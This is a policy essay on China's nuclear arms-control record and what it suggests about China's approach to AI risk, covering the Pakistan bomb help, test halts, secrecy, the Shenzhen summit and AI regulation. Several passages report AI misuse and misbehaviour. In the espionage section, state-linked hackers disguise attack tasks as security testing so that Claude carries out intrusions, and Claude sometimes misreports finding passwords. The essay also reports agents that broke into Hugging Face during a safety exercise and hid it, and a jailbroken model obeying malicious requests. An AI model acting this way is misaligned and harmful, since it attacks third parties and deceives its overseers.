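China could keep its promise never to use nuclear weapons first and still help another country build a bomb, test new warheads in secret or refuse to discuss its arsenal. A government that was cautious about nuclear weapons in general would probably have been careful in these areas too, but China was not careful about exports until at least the 1990s.

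### Help for Pakistan's bomb

Pakistan set out to build nuclear weapons in the 1970s because of India, which had fought a border war with China in 1962 and exploded a nuclear device in 1974. In a June 1983 briefing paper, since declassified, US State Department officials concluded that China had helped Pakistan's weapons programme. They believed the two countries had worked together on producing fissile material and possibly on bomb design.

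Physical evidence turned up twenty years later, when Libya gave up its weapons programme and handed over bomb plans it had bought from the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had run Pakistan's uranium enrichment. Some of the pages were in Chinese, and experts matched the design to a warhead that China tested in 1966. A Chinese design therefore almost certainly reached Pakistan before Khan's network sold it to Libya. The papers don't show who in Beijing approved the transfer, or whether anyone there foresaw the resale.

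Other claims rest on weaker evidence. In accounts that the *Washington Post* published in 2009, Khan said China had given Pakistan 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in 1982, enough for two bombs. He wrote them after Pakistan had put him under house arrest, when he had good reason to show that governments had supported his work. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, and Danny Stillman, a former head of intelligence at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, say China tested a bomb for Pakistan at Lop Nor in 1990, but no public document confirms their claim. China has denied helping Pakistan get the bomb, and Premier Zhao Ziyang said in Washington in January 1984 that his country did not help others develop nuclear weapons.

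Even the well-supported part of this history fits poorly with the view that restraint was a settled habit. Mao and Deng's beliefs about how many weapons China needed implied nothing about whether it should help Pakistan. In 1964 the Chinese government had argued that nuclear abolition would become more likely once the nuclear powers' opponents had the bomb. The adversary explanation fits better, since a nuclear-armed Pakistan would keep India occupied. So does opportunism, because China gave up little by helping and other countries bore most of the risk.

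### Joining the export rules

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets the five countries that tested a bomb before 1967 keep their nuclear weapons but forbids them to help anyone else get them. China long condemned the treaty as discriminatory and joined in March 1992, 22 years after it took effect. China also came late to the other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Began | China's position |
|---|---|---|
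| International Atomic Energy Agency | 1957 | Joined in 1984 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | In force 1970 | Joined in 1992 |
| Zangger Committee (list of nuclear exports that need safeguards) | 1971 | Joined in 1997 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (wider export rules) | 1974 | Joined in 2004 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Applied in 2004, not admitted |

Some of the delay was not China's choice, because the People's Republic had no seat at the United Nations until 1971.

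Joining the NPT did not immediately stop Chinese companies from making sensitive exports. In 1995 a state-owned firm sold Khan's laboratory about 5,000 ring magnets, parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, for roughly $70,000. The United States threatened sanctions but eventually accepted that China's leaders might not have known about the sale. In May 1996 China promised not to help nuclear plants that international inspectors could not visit, and in 1997 it issued its first detailed nuclear export regulations.

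In return, China gained access to American reactors. The United States and China had signed an agreement on civilian nuclear trade in 1985, but American companies could not sell China reactors under it until the president certified China's conduct on proliferation. President Clinton did so in January 1998, after China had issued the regulations and promised to start no new nuclear projects in Iran. China's conduct did improve, partly because of American pressure and this commercial reward.

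Pakistan remained an exception. The Nuclear Suppliers Group bars reactor sales to countries that don't put all their nuclear plants under inspection. China joined the group in 2004 and then built more reactors in Pakistan. It said an earlier contract covered them, which the United States disputed. Inspectors visit those reactors, so exporting them is much less dangerous than exporting a bomb design. The United States also weakened the rule in 2008 by persuading the group to exempt India.

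### The halt in nuclear testing

China carried out its 45th and last acknowledged nuclear test on 29 July 1996. It announced the same day that it would stop testing from 30 July, and it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September. Russia, Britain and the United States had all stopped testing by the end of 1992. China carried out seven tests between October 1993 and July 1996. According to Zhang, today's new missiles carry warheads designed before China stopped testing. This suggests that China stopped once it had the warhead designs it needed.

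In *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, an article for the website Lawfare, Wu (2025), now at Tsinghua University, gives more weight to what China lost. By his count the United States had carried out 1,050 tests, so the ban kept China far behind in testing experience and made it harder to improve the reliability of its warheads and design new ones. Wu says that in 1963 the existing nuclear powers tried to bring China into a partial test ban to keep it from getting the bomb. Later proposals, he says, convinced Chinese leaders that the superpowers would test as much as they needed and then restrict everyone else.

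Both accounts can be right. China had enough designs for a retaliatory force, and it still accepted a permanent disadvantage by halting nuclear tests. This makes the halt, if China has kept to it, better evidence of restraint than the no-first-use pledge alone.

The treaty has never taken effect, because 44 named countries must ratify it first. China and the United States are among those that haven't, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

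### The allegation of secret tests

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and hiding them by "decoupling", or setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. Another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. China denied the charge. The organisation that monitors the test ban said the station had recorded two very small events, twelve seconds apart, and that these data were not enough to determine their cause.

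The signal can't settle the matter, as a rough calculation shows. Seismologists often estimate the magnitude of an explosion in hard rock as 4.45 plus 0.75 times the base-10 logarithm of its yield in kilotons. A magnitude of 2.75 then corresponds to about 5 tonnes of conventional explosive. A large enough cavity can weaken the signal by a factor of at most around 70, so the true yield could be nearly 400 tonnes. But an event that small could also be a minor earthquake. The American government may have better evidence that it hasn't released.

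Business Standard's *What China's nuclear turn means for India* notes that the Lop Nor site is expanding. The expansion is consistent with preparations for a test, but also with experiments that produce no self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which the treaty allows. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Chinese and American officials met quietly during 2026, on the sidelines of international gatherings, to discuss the allegation. Dodge and Hochberg claim that China would cheat on an AI treaty, but their argument lacks an example of cheating from arms control. The allegation would provide one if it is true.

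### The treaties China offers

China has also proposed agreements of its own. In January 1994 it gave the other four recognised nuclear powers a draft treaty in which each would promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The five never negotiated it, but that September Jiang Zemin and Boris Yeltsin declared that China and Russia would not use nuclear weapons first against each other and would stop aiming strategic missiles at each other. Russia had dropped its general no-first-use policy the year before, so its pledge to China went further than its general policy. Neither country could verify that the other had stopped aiming missiles at it, since crews can enter new targets in minutes.

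In July 2024, China put the idea to the other four again in a paper for a meeting of NPT members, suggesting either a treaty or a joint political statement. Its 2025 white paper repeats the proposal. Critics call it unenforceable and potentially counterproductive, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*.

The proposal is also one-sided. China would give up nothing it hasn't already renounced, while the United States would lose the option of using nuclear weapons first to defend its allies. Some of those allies might then want nuclear weapons of their own. China may still be sincere, but an opportunistic government would make the same offer because it would give up so little.

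According to Asia Times, the white paper also supports a treaty to end production of fissile material for weapons, notifications of missile launches and talks among the five recognised nuclear powers. But China has consistently refused to accept a limit on the number of its own nuclear weapons.

### Why China refuses limits

Chinese officials say the United States and Russia have "special and primary responsibilities" to cut first, because their arsenals are so much larger. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* puts the totals at more than 5,000 warheads each, against just over 600 for China. The American and Russian totals include retired weapons, but the gap is large even without them.

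In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to shame China into joining its arms control talks with Russia. At a meeting in Vienna, the American envoy set out Chinese flags in front of empty chairs and posted a photograph of them. China stayed away, and Wu thinks such pressure only confirms China's belief that arms control is a political weapon.

China's refusal has since affected limits on the United States and Russia too. New START, the last treaty capping the two countries' strategic forces, expired in February 2026. Digi24 reports that Washington did not renew it because it didn't want to be bound while China was free to build up its arsenal. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) also names Russia's war in Ukraine as a key obstacle.

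President Trump says China has now set a condition for ending its nuclear buildup. He told Fox News in November that the Chinese would stop building if the United States got rid of 2,000 weapons. China has not confirmed this. That would cut the American stockpile from about 3,700 to 1,700, still nearly three times China's 620, so China would be asking for much less than parity. Trump called the cut "a hard thing" for him to do.

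China might accept a limit on launchers more readily than a limit on warheads. The European Council on Foreign Relations cites Jeffrey Lewis's point that China would probably stay below New START's ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loaded every launcher it has. Published estimates put the total at 642, made up of 550 launchers for intercontinental missiles, 72 submarine tubes and 20 bombers. China could therefore observe the ceiling without giving up anything it has built, though it would have to forgo the much larger expansion that American planners worry about. The council warns that such an arrangement could become unstable without formal verification.

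### Secrecy as protection for a small force

A country with few missiles can lose them all if an enemy knows where they are. Suppose it hides 20 missiles among 200 shelters, and an attacker can destroy any shelter with one warhead. An attacker that fires 100 warheads without knowing which shelters are occupied will, on average, destroy ten missiles and leave ten. If inspectors publish the locations and the missiles aren't moved, 20 warheads can destroy them all. A country with a thousand missiles spread over land and sea can disclose far more with less risk of losing its whole force.

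This argument justifies hiding where the missiles are. It is a much weaker reason to hide how many China plans to build, because knowing the total doesn't help an enemy target them. China's leaders might answer that uncertainty about the total also deters an attacker. That was reasonable when China had a few dozen long-range missiles, but it is harder to accept now that China has 320 new silos in the desert, visible to commercial satellites.

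Semafor's *China’s nuclear thinking has shifted*, which summarises an essay by Tong Zhao, says even many top officials and experts in China don't know the government's nuclear strategy. Those experts may therefore give foreigners sincere reassurances without knowing whether they are true.

China is more open when it controls what it discloses. It has a launch notification agreement with Russia but has refused to commit to new agreements. Yet it told the United States and others in advance about its missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. Voluntary notice of a test warns other countries as well as required notice would, but they can't count on being told about the next test.

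### The talks of November 2023

American and Chinese officials met in Washington in November 2023 to discuss nuclear arms control. By then the Biden administration had largely given up on numerical limits. According to The Diplomat (2024), it gave more weight to missile launch notifications, the risks of artificial intelligence and an agreement to keep a "human in the loop". The Americans also asked for more openness about China's arsenal. The talks reportedly made little progress.

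China didn't schedule a second round, and in July 2024 its foreign ministry announced that it had suspended the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing was using the talks to press Washington on another issue. Washington had done the same when it broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine. But if talks are meant to prevent a war over Taiwan, a dispute over Taiwan is a bad reason to stop them. Still, that November Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

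### Two Chinese critics of the policy

Wu defends the historical reasons for China's attitude but wants the attitude to change. The American and Soviet governments, he writes, each worried most that the other feared a surprise attack, so they set up hotlines, crisis centres and launch notifications. China's arms control policy aimed instead to protect its military modernisation from foreign restraints, so Beijing gave priority to building a force that could retaliate over reassuring other countries. Wu thinks China should now see reassurance as serving all the nuclear powers, including itself.

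Wu expects this to come slowly, through what he calls nuclear learning. Since the mid-1980s, unofficial meetings have trained younger Chinese scholars, and some have let officers of the missile force hear foreign debates. In 2019 the Pentagon stopped paying for the meetings that gave officers this chance, because official talks were making no progress. Wu regrets that decision. He also asks Washington to limit its strategic weapons and accept that it is vulnerable to Chinese retaliation. He says Chinese strategists are unlikely to see reducing risk as a shared interest until they believe their forces can survive a first strike.

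Zhao's *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in September 2026, is more even-handed about who should act. Zhao sees little prospect of arms control agreements soon. He asks both governments to examine how their policies look to the other side, and suggests limited steps on openness, signalling and restraint in six areas, including missile defence, outer space and the credibility of no first use.

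His account of how the two sides judge aggression explains much of the deadlock. Mainstream Chinese analysts ask whether a country would use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it aims to win a nuclear war. By those tests the United States looks aggressive and China doesn't, however many silos China builds. American strategists see an unexplained expansion and assume that China, like any nuclear power, would use its weapons for coercion. Someone who applies the Chinese tests can sincerely believe that China is still restrained and has no duty to explain the expansion.

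The secrecy may therefore be hurting China. The Belfer Center's *Opportunities for U.S.–China Nuclear Tension‑Reduction* argues that a build-up with no stated end will force the United States to assume the worst and respond accordingly. Digi24, relaying an analysis in *Foreign Affairs*, makes the same point about missile defences, which Beijing fears. The analysis cites Zhao's suggestion that both countries be more open about their shorter-range nuclear weapons, the ones most likely to matter in a regional war. Burds (2024), in *The Security Paradox in China-U.S. Relations*, also wants each side to say more about its plans and when it would use the weapons.

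If Wu is right that weakness keeps China from talking, China should become more willing to talk as its missiles become safer from attack. It has shown little sign of that so far, though Wu could reply that American plans for a new missile shield, Golden Dome, have kept Chinese strategists nervous.

### The Shenzhen summit

Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the first summit between the three countries' leaders. Trump wanted to discuss "denuclearization", while Beijing spoke of promoting strategic stability. The day before the summit, Zhang (2026) advised them in *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen* to agree on principles, leave the numbers for later and tell their experts to start negotiating.

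The three leaders' declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), has four points, and only the last is about nuclear weapons. In it the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on in 1985. They also say their countries "will conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The other points concern the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts.

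The declaration sets no date for the dialogue and contains no limits on weapons. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) points out that the declaration doesn't mention negotiations on a three-way reduction treaty, which Trump has wanted since his first term. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Xi had called for regular high-level meetings and a way for the three countries to communicate in a crisis, but neither is in the text.

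The Arms Control Association noticed an omission that may matter more. In remarks released before the meeting, Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons but did not repeat that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will negotiate. He may have been trying to make talks easier, or he may have left the condition out of a short speech to his guests. One omission is weak evidence, since the no-first-use pledge was missing from the 2013 white paper and later came back.

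Little had followed by the end of the month. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would stay in touch at working level. On 25 November Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said diplomats would follow up on what the leaders had discussed, but no three-way consultations on nuclear risks were planned yet, according to the Russian site Life.ru. The Straits Times' *Why the world faces a new nuclear arms race* notes that all three governments are still expanding or upgrading their arsenals.

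Shenzhen is best read as a small change in China's willingness to talk. China had refused for years to discuss nuclear weapons in three-way talks. It has now agreed to do so in principle, but it hasn't accepted any obligation to give up warheads.

### What carries over to AI

Wu and Zhao write about nuclear weapons, so using this history to forecast China's handling of AI goes beyond their arguments. The Pakistani case is the most troubling part of the history, because China never used a nuclear weapon in war, yet one of its designs was sold to Libya. A government could likewise rule out attacking anyone with AI and still let dangerous systems spread, for instance by allowing companies to publish open-weight models.

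China's export rules helped, but they came more than a decade after the bomb design had left the country. The ring magnet sale is also a warning, because a state-owned company made it three years after China joined the NPT, perhaps without the leadership knowing. AI companies have more freedom than that firm had, and they can publish a model faster than it could ship 5,000 magnets.

China's lateness in joining nuclear agreements is less certain to recur with AI. The nuclear powers drafted the partial test ban and the NPT when Beijing had no seat at the United Nations, and they aimed the test ban partly at China. China is now the second AI power, and governments are still working out the rules for AI, so it can shape them to suit itself. Perry World House, which does connect nuclear weapons and AI, calls China a global leader in AI alongside the United States. It thinks agreements on AI in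 nuclear forces may be easier to reach than those on most other nuclear or AI questions. The nuclear record suggests that China would want something in return for accepting a limit on its AI.

Secrecy would do the most harm in an accident. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University to apply ideas from arms control to AI. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the country under attack might have minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the interference. Jiang proposes a military hotline for such incidents. He also wants an agreed definition of "meaningful human control", so that the US and China can't use the same words to justify different degrees of automation.

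China might well agree to an AI hotline, since Xi asked for something similar at Shenzhen, but it might not answer calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If Beijing treated an AI hotline as it treated that call and the 2023 nuclear talks, it would be most likely to leave calls unanswered when relations were already bad. An official who did answer might not have been told what the AI system was doing.

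## What China has done about catastrophic AI risk

Chinese leaders often say that people must keep control of AI. Both a cautious government and an opportunistic one would say this, because it requires no sacrifice. Rules that bind companies are better evidence of what China intends, as are acts in which its government sacrifices money, time or an advantage over the United States.

### What officials have said

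In its November 2025 arms control white paper, China's government says that military AI systems "must remain under human control at all times" and calls for an international framework to govern them, according to the Jamestown Foundation. It wants to prevent risks and limit the technology's spread by strengthening military ethics and security education, which would require little sacrifice from China.

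Jiang (2025), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, adds that Beijing blames the growing danger on certain countries acting unilaterally rather than on the technologies themselves. If Beijing holds this view, it has less reason to worry about its own laboratories.

Senior officials have also talked about the dangers of civilian AI. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that nobody can safely accelerate without working brakes. That April, Xi told the Politburo that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems.

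In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai, three days after the Trump administration published its own AI plan. China's plan calls for risk assessments and for stricter management of riskier systems, but much of it is about spreading AI, through open-source software, data centres and help for developing countries. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, and Xi promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific summit that autumn.

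An organisation based in Shanghai would give China influence over AI rules whether or not it made AI safer. Dodge and Hochberg go further and see China's support for international limits as a way to slow the United States. Still, China's public position doesn't simply copy the American one. Its foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. ("SI" stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

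### The promise about nuclear decisions

China's nuclear policy has one formal link to AI. When Xi and President Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment in 2022.

The statement took more than a year to negotiate, although China had no known plan to let a machine launch its missiles. The delay suggests Beijing was reluctant to make Washington even an easy promise about nuclear weapons, which fits its refusal to accept limits on its arsenal. The delay is weak evidence about China's approach to AI, because the two governments were also quarrelling over Taiwan, and China had suspended their nuclear talks that July.

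Jiang says human control is meant to stop "other people or machines" from making unauthorised decisions, so that national leaders keep absolute control of nuclear weapons. This applies China's long-standing insistence on central command to software, and supports the earlier guess that this part of its nuclear record would carry over to AI.

The promise covers only the final decision, and an AI system could mislead the person who makes it. Suppose an early-warning system examines a million signals, one of which comes from a real attack. If the system always recognises a real attack but mistakes one in 100,000 harmless signals for one, it would raise about ten false alarms and one true one. A human would still decide whether to fire, but about ten of the eleven warnings would be wrong.

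Some Chinese experts whom Jiang cites think no first use reduces this danger, because a country that waits for an attack can have a simpler command system and its leaders are under less time pressure. This is one of the few places where a Chinese scholar argues directly from nuclear restraint to AI safety. But the argument depends on China actually waiting. If it adopted launch on warning, its leaders would have minutes to judge an alarm, even if they still meant to keep the no-first-use pledge.

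Jiang, a scholar, wants Beijing and Washington to go beyond the 2024 statement. He suggests that they promise not to attack the AI in each other's nuclear command systems, including by corrupting its data, and to keep nuclear weapons off unmanned platforms, starting in disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait. His proposals are not Chinese policy, but such promises would be more informative than the 2024 statement because each would rule out something that one side might want to do.

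In November 2026 the two governments appeared to extend the principle to other military decisions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA points out that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control.

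*O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, published by the Czech site Centrum.cz, notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Washington has not explained whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Until both governments put something in writing, the only evidence for the wider promise is one American official's account.

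### Military AI

China has been selective about international declarations on military AI. In February 2023 it endorsed a general call to action at a conference in The Hague, but it has not joined the political declaration on responsible military AI that the United States launched that month. At the follow-up conference in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed document, but China did not.

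China did not endorse the Seoul document, which called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. It accepted much the same principle in Lima two months later, so it probably objected to something else. Chinese diplomats prefer to negotiate such rules at the United Nations, and China has long distrusted agreements drafted by other powers. When the conference met again in Spain in February 2026, neither China nor the United States endorsed the resulting document.

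China would also ban only a very narrow class of autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for the United Nations, it described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, operates without any human control throughout its mission, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns on its own in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want a weapon like that. A drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch would not meet the description.

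Meanwhile, China's army is developing AI for military use. China's 2019 defence white paper said war was evolving towards "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI plays a large part. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the army wants to use AI to decide and act faster than its enemies. Liao worries that commanders under wartime pressure will rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments say clearly which decisions humans must make.

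None of this breaks China's promises, and the United States is doing much the same. But China's calls for human control have not yet required the army to give up anything it is known to want.

### What developers must do before release

China regulates AI companies more heavily than its foreign policy statements suggest. Under interim rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators can refuse registration, so the rules can delay a profitable product.

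The tests mainly concern what the model says. A technical standard issued in February 2024 lists 31 risks, including challenges to socialist values, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Companies must ask the model at least 1,000 randomly chosen test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.

That is a sensible way to find common faults, but it can easily miss rare and catastrophic ones. A model that behaved disastrously in one conversation out of 10,000 would have about a 90 per cent chance of answering 1,000 questions without doing so, and it could still pass if it failed once.

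The 2023 rules also exempt developers that don't offer their systems to the public in China. A company can therefore train a powerful model and use it internally without this assessment, even though an AI system can do harm before its release. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes how nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. A Chinese test of a finished chatbot would not have prevented that kind of accident.

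In September 2025, China's regulators published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide for companies and for the bodies that write technical standards. It warns that AI might make unexpected leaps in ability, acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. It also warns that models could help people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. To prevent loss of control, it recommends that humans make the final decision at critical points and that operators be able to shut systems down in an emergency.

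A Western laboratory's safety policy might contain the same list. But the framework is voluntary and doesn't set a level of dangerous ability at which a company must stop training. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 give AI safety a firmer legal basis, but they call for better risk monitoring and supervision only in general terms. The framework could become more important if regulators turn its advice into compulsory standards, as they often do in China.

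The China AI Safety and Development Association, which started work in February 2025, is the country's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. It is a network of existing universities and research institutes, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Carnegie Endowment found that the association's main job at first was to represent China in international discussions. Its members also advise the government and study dangerous abilities in AI models, but the association can't stop a company from releasing a model.

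In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, also signed voluntary commitments to test their models for danger and to be more open about safety. Outsiders cannot easily check how much testing the companies do.

China's binding rules are strictest where AI threatens political control, while the documents that deal with catastrophe are mostly advice. Critics of the nuclear comparison expected this pattern. The rules may still be useful for safety, because a regulator that already examines models for political content has staff, legal powers and contacts in every large AI company. China could therefore add tests for dangerous abilities faster than a country that first had to create such a regulator.

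### Espionage with Claude

In November 2025 the American company Anthropic announced that hackers had used its AI model Claude in an espionage campaign, which it attributed with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group tried to break into about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

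The attackers broke the work into small tasks and told Claude that it was helping a security company test its defences. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack. Claude also made mistakes, sometimes claiming to have found passwords that didn't work.

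Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic for much of this, because it published few technical details that other researchers could check. Some security experts thought the company overstated how independently the AI had worked. China denies carrying out such attacks. Jiang cites Anthropic's report as proof that ordinary cyber defences can't cope with AI agents, but doesn't mention whom the company blamed.

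If the attribution is right, part of the Chinese state, or hackers working for it, let an AI system attack foreign computers with little supervision. The operation was spying, which most large states do, not an attempt to cause a catastrophe. But it fits badly with a settled habit of caution and the government's statements about human control. It fits better with Cunningham's history of how the army sought leverage short of nuclear war, because cyber operations were one of the tools China chose.

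Humans still approved the main steps, so the attackers may have thought they were in control. They were also using a model from Anthropic, a foreign company, which could see what they were doing and close their accounts. It could not have done that if they had run an open-weight model on their own machines.

### Open-weight models

Chinese companies have published many of the world's most capable open-weight models. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, came close to the best American reasoning models of the time, and its licence let anyone sell products based on it. Alibaba and Moonshot AI have also published strong models.

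Publishing a model lets researchers study its workings and lets poorer countries use it without depending on a foreign company, but it also lets users remove the safeguards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that one version of R1 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The US government wants customers to prefer American AI, and those models are now old, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

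Such releases could spread dangerous technology, as China's nuclear help for Pakistan did. China gave that help for strategic advantage against India, whereas Chinese companies publish models to attract users and engineers and to weaken rivals that charge for access. American companies also publish open-weight models, though their strongest systems have generally stayed closed.

The Chinese government promotes open-source AI in its Global AI Governance Action Plan. The safety framework it published two months later warns that faults in an open model spread to everything built on it and that criminals can adapt such models. Chinese officials therefore know about these risks and have so far accepted them.

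Whether this was reckless depends on how dangerous the models were. A government might reasonably allow the release of models that give little help to a terrorist and plan to stop releases once models give more. A decision to withhold a model because tests had found it dangerous would be evidence of caution, but the Chinese government is not publicly known to have made one. A company's decision to stop publishing its best model would be weaker evidence, because the company might only want to charge for it.

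### Whether China is racing

In November 2024 an advisory commission to the US Congress recommended an AI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project because it assumed China was racing towards artificial general intelligence. Several writers on AI safety replied that China looked more like a fast follower, a country that lets others find out what works and then copies it cheaply.

Suppose the leader tries ten research ideas that cost 10 units each, and one succeeds. The leader has spent 100 units, but a follower that learns which idea worked might reproduce it for 20, without paying for the nine failures. If the leader slowed down, the follower would have less to copy and would have to spend far more to maintain its pace. On this argument, the United States largely sets the pace of Chinese AI and could slow both countries by slowing itself.

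Some later events support the argument. In August 2025 the State Council published a plan, mostly about spreading AI through the economy, that aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. If the accusation is true, the companies were acting as a follower would.

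Spending figures support the same conclusion. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors in AI, promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on computing over three years. Amazon spent more than $100 billion on capital investment in 2025 alone, though some of that went to warehouses.

The evidence from chips is harder to interpret. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. A government determined to have the best AI as soon as possible would presumably buy every good chip it could. China seems willing to accept slower progress for now so that it can stop depending on the United States.

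But this could also be preparation for a longer race. A country that expects its rival to cut off supplies is wise not to depend on them. On 16 November the US Commerce Department again restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent also had a reason to describe Chinese chips as weak, because he was defending his government's export policy.

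The gap between Chinese and American AI models is smaller than the gap in chips. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. If he is right, China could become less content to follow the United States.

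Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that artificial superintelligence was the goal. DeepSeek's founder had long said that his company was aiming for general intelligence. These ambitions are not government policy, but companies in China can pursue them only if the government at least tolerates it.

The fast-follower argument therefore describes China's behaviour so far fairly well but is less reliable as a forecast. It explains why a country that is behind spends less, but not what that country would do once it had nobody ahead to copy. A follower is also not necessarily careful, since it may copy a dangerous ability without the safety work, which is harder to see from outside.

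### The dialogue with the United States

Chinese and American accounts differ on whether the US–China AI dialogue announced in September 2026 has begun. China's commerce ministry says the first session took place that month, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). CCTV News reported that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it. The American government described the talks due in November as the first, according to Yeni Şafak.

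The two sides also use different names for the dialogue. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) refers only to a dialogue on artificial intelligence and a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that both governments had confirmed the next session for 27 November. No public account of that session had appeared by early December, so it may have been postponed or held quietly.

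The proposed agenda for the US-China AI dialogue is more serious than the uncertainty about dates suggests. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists three subjects. The first is a shared way of grading risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. The second is rules for reporting accidents, including what each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. The third is bringing more countries into the discussion. According to the post, the September session was too short to settle specific questions.

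Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese news site Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) argues that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the talks closer to preventing incidents, whereas an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong.

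Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the incident channel could work, each government would need a system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission.

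China already makes network operators report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, so part of such a system exists. But near misses inside a laboratory might not count as cybersecurity incidents, and the other country could learn the most from those. Reporting them would also reveal what the laboratory was working on.

The channel would test whether China will relax its secrecy. China has voluntarily given notice of some missile tests but has avoided new obligations to do so. A promise to report AI accidents within a fixed time, with consequences for failing to report, would go further than this nuclear practice, whereas an optional hotline would not.

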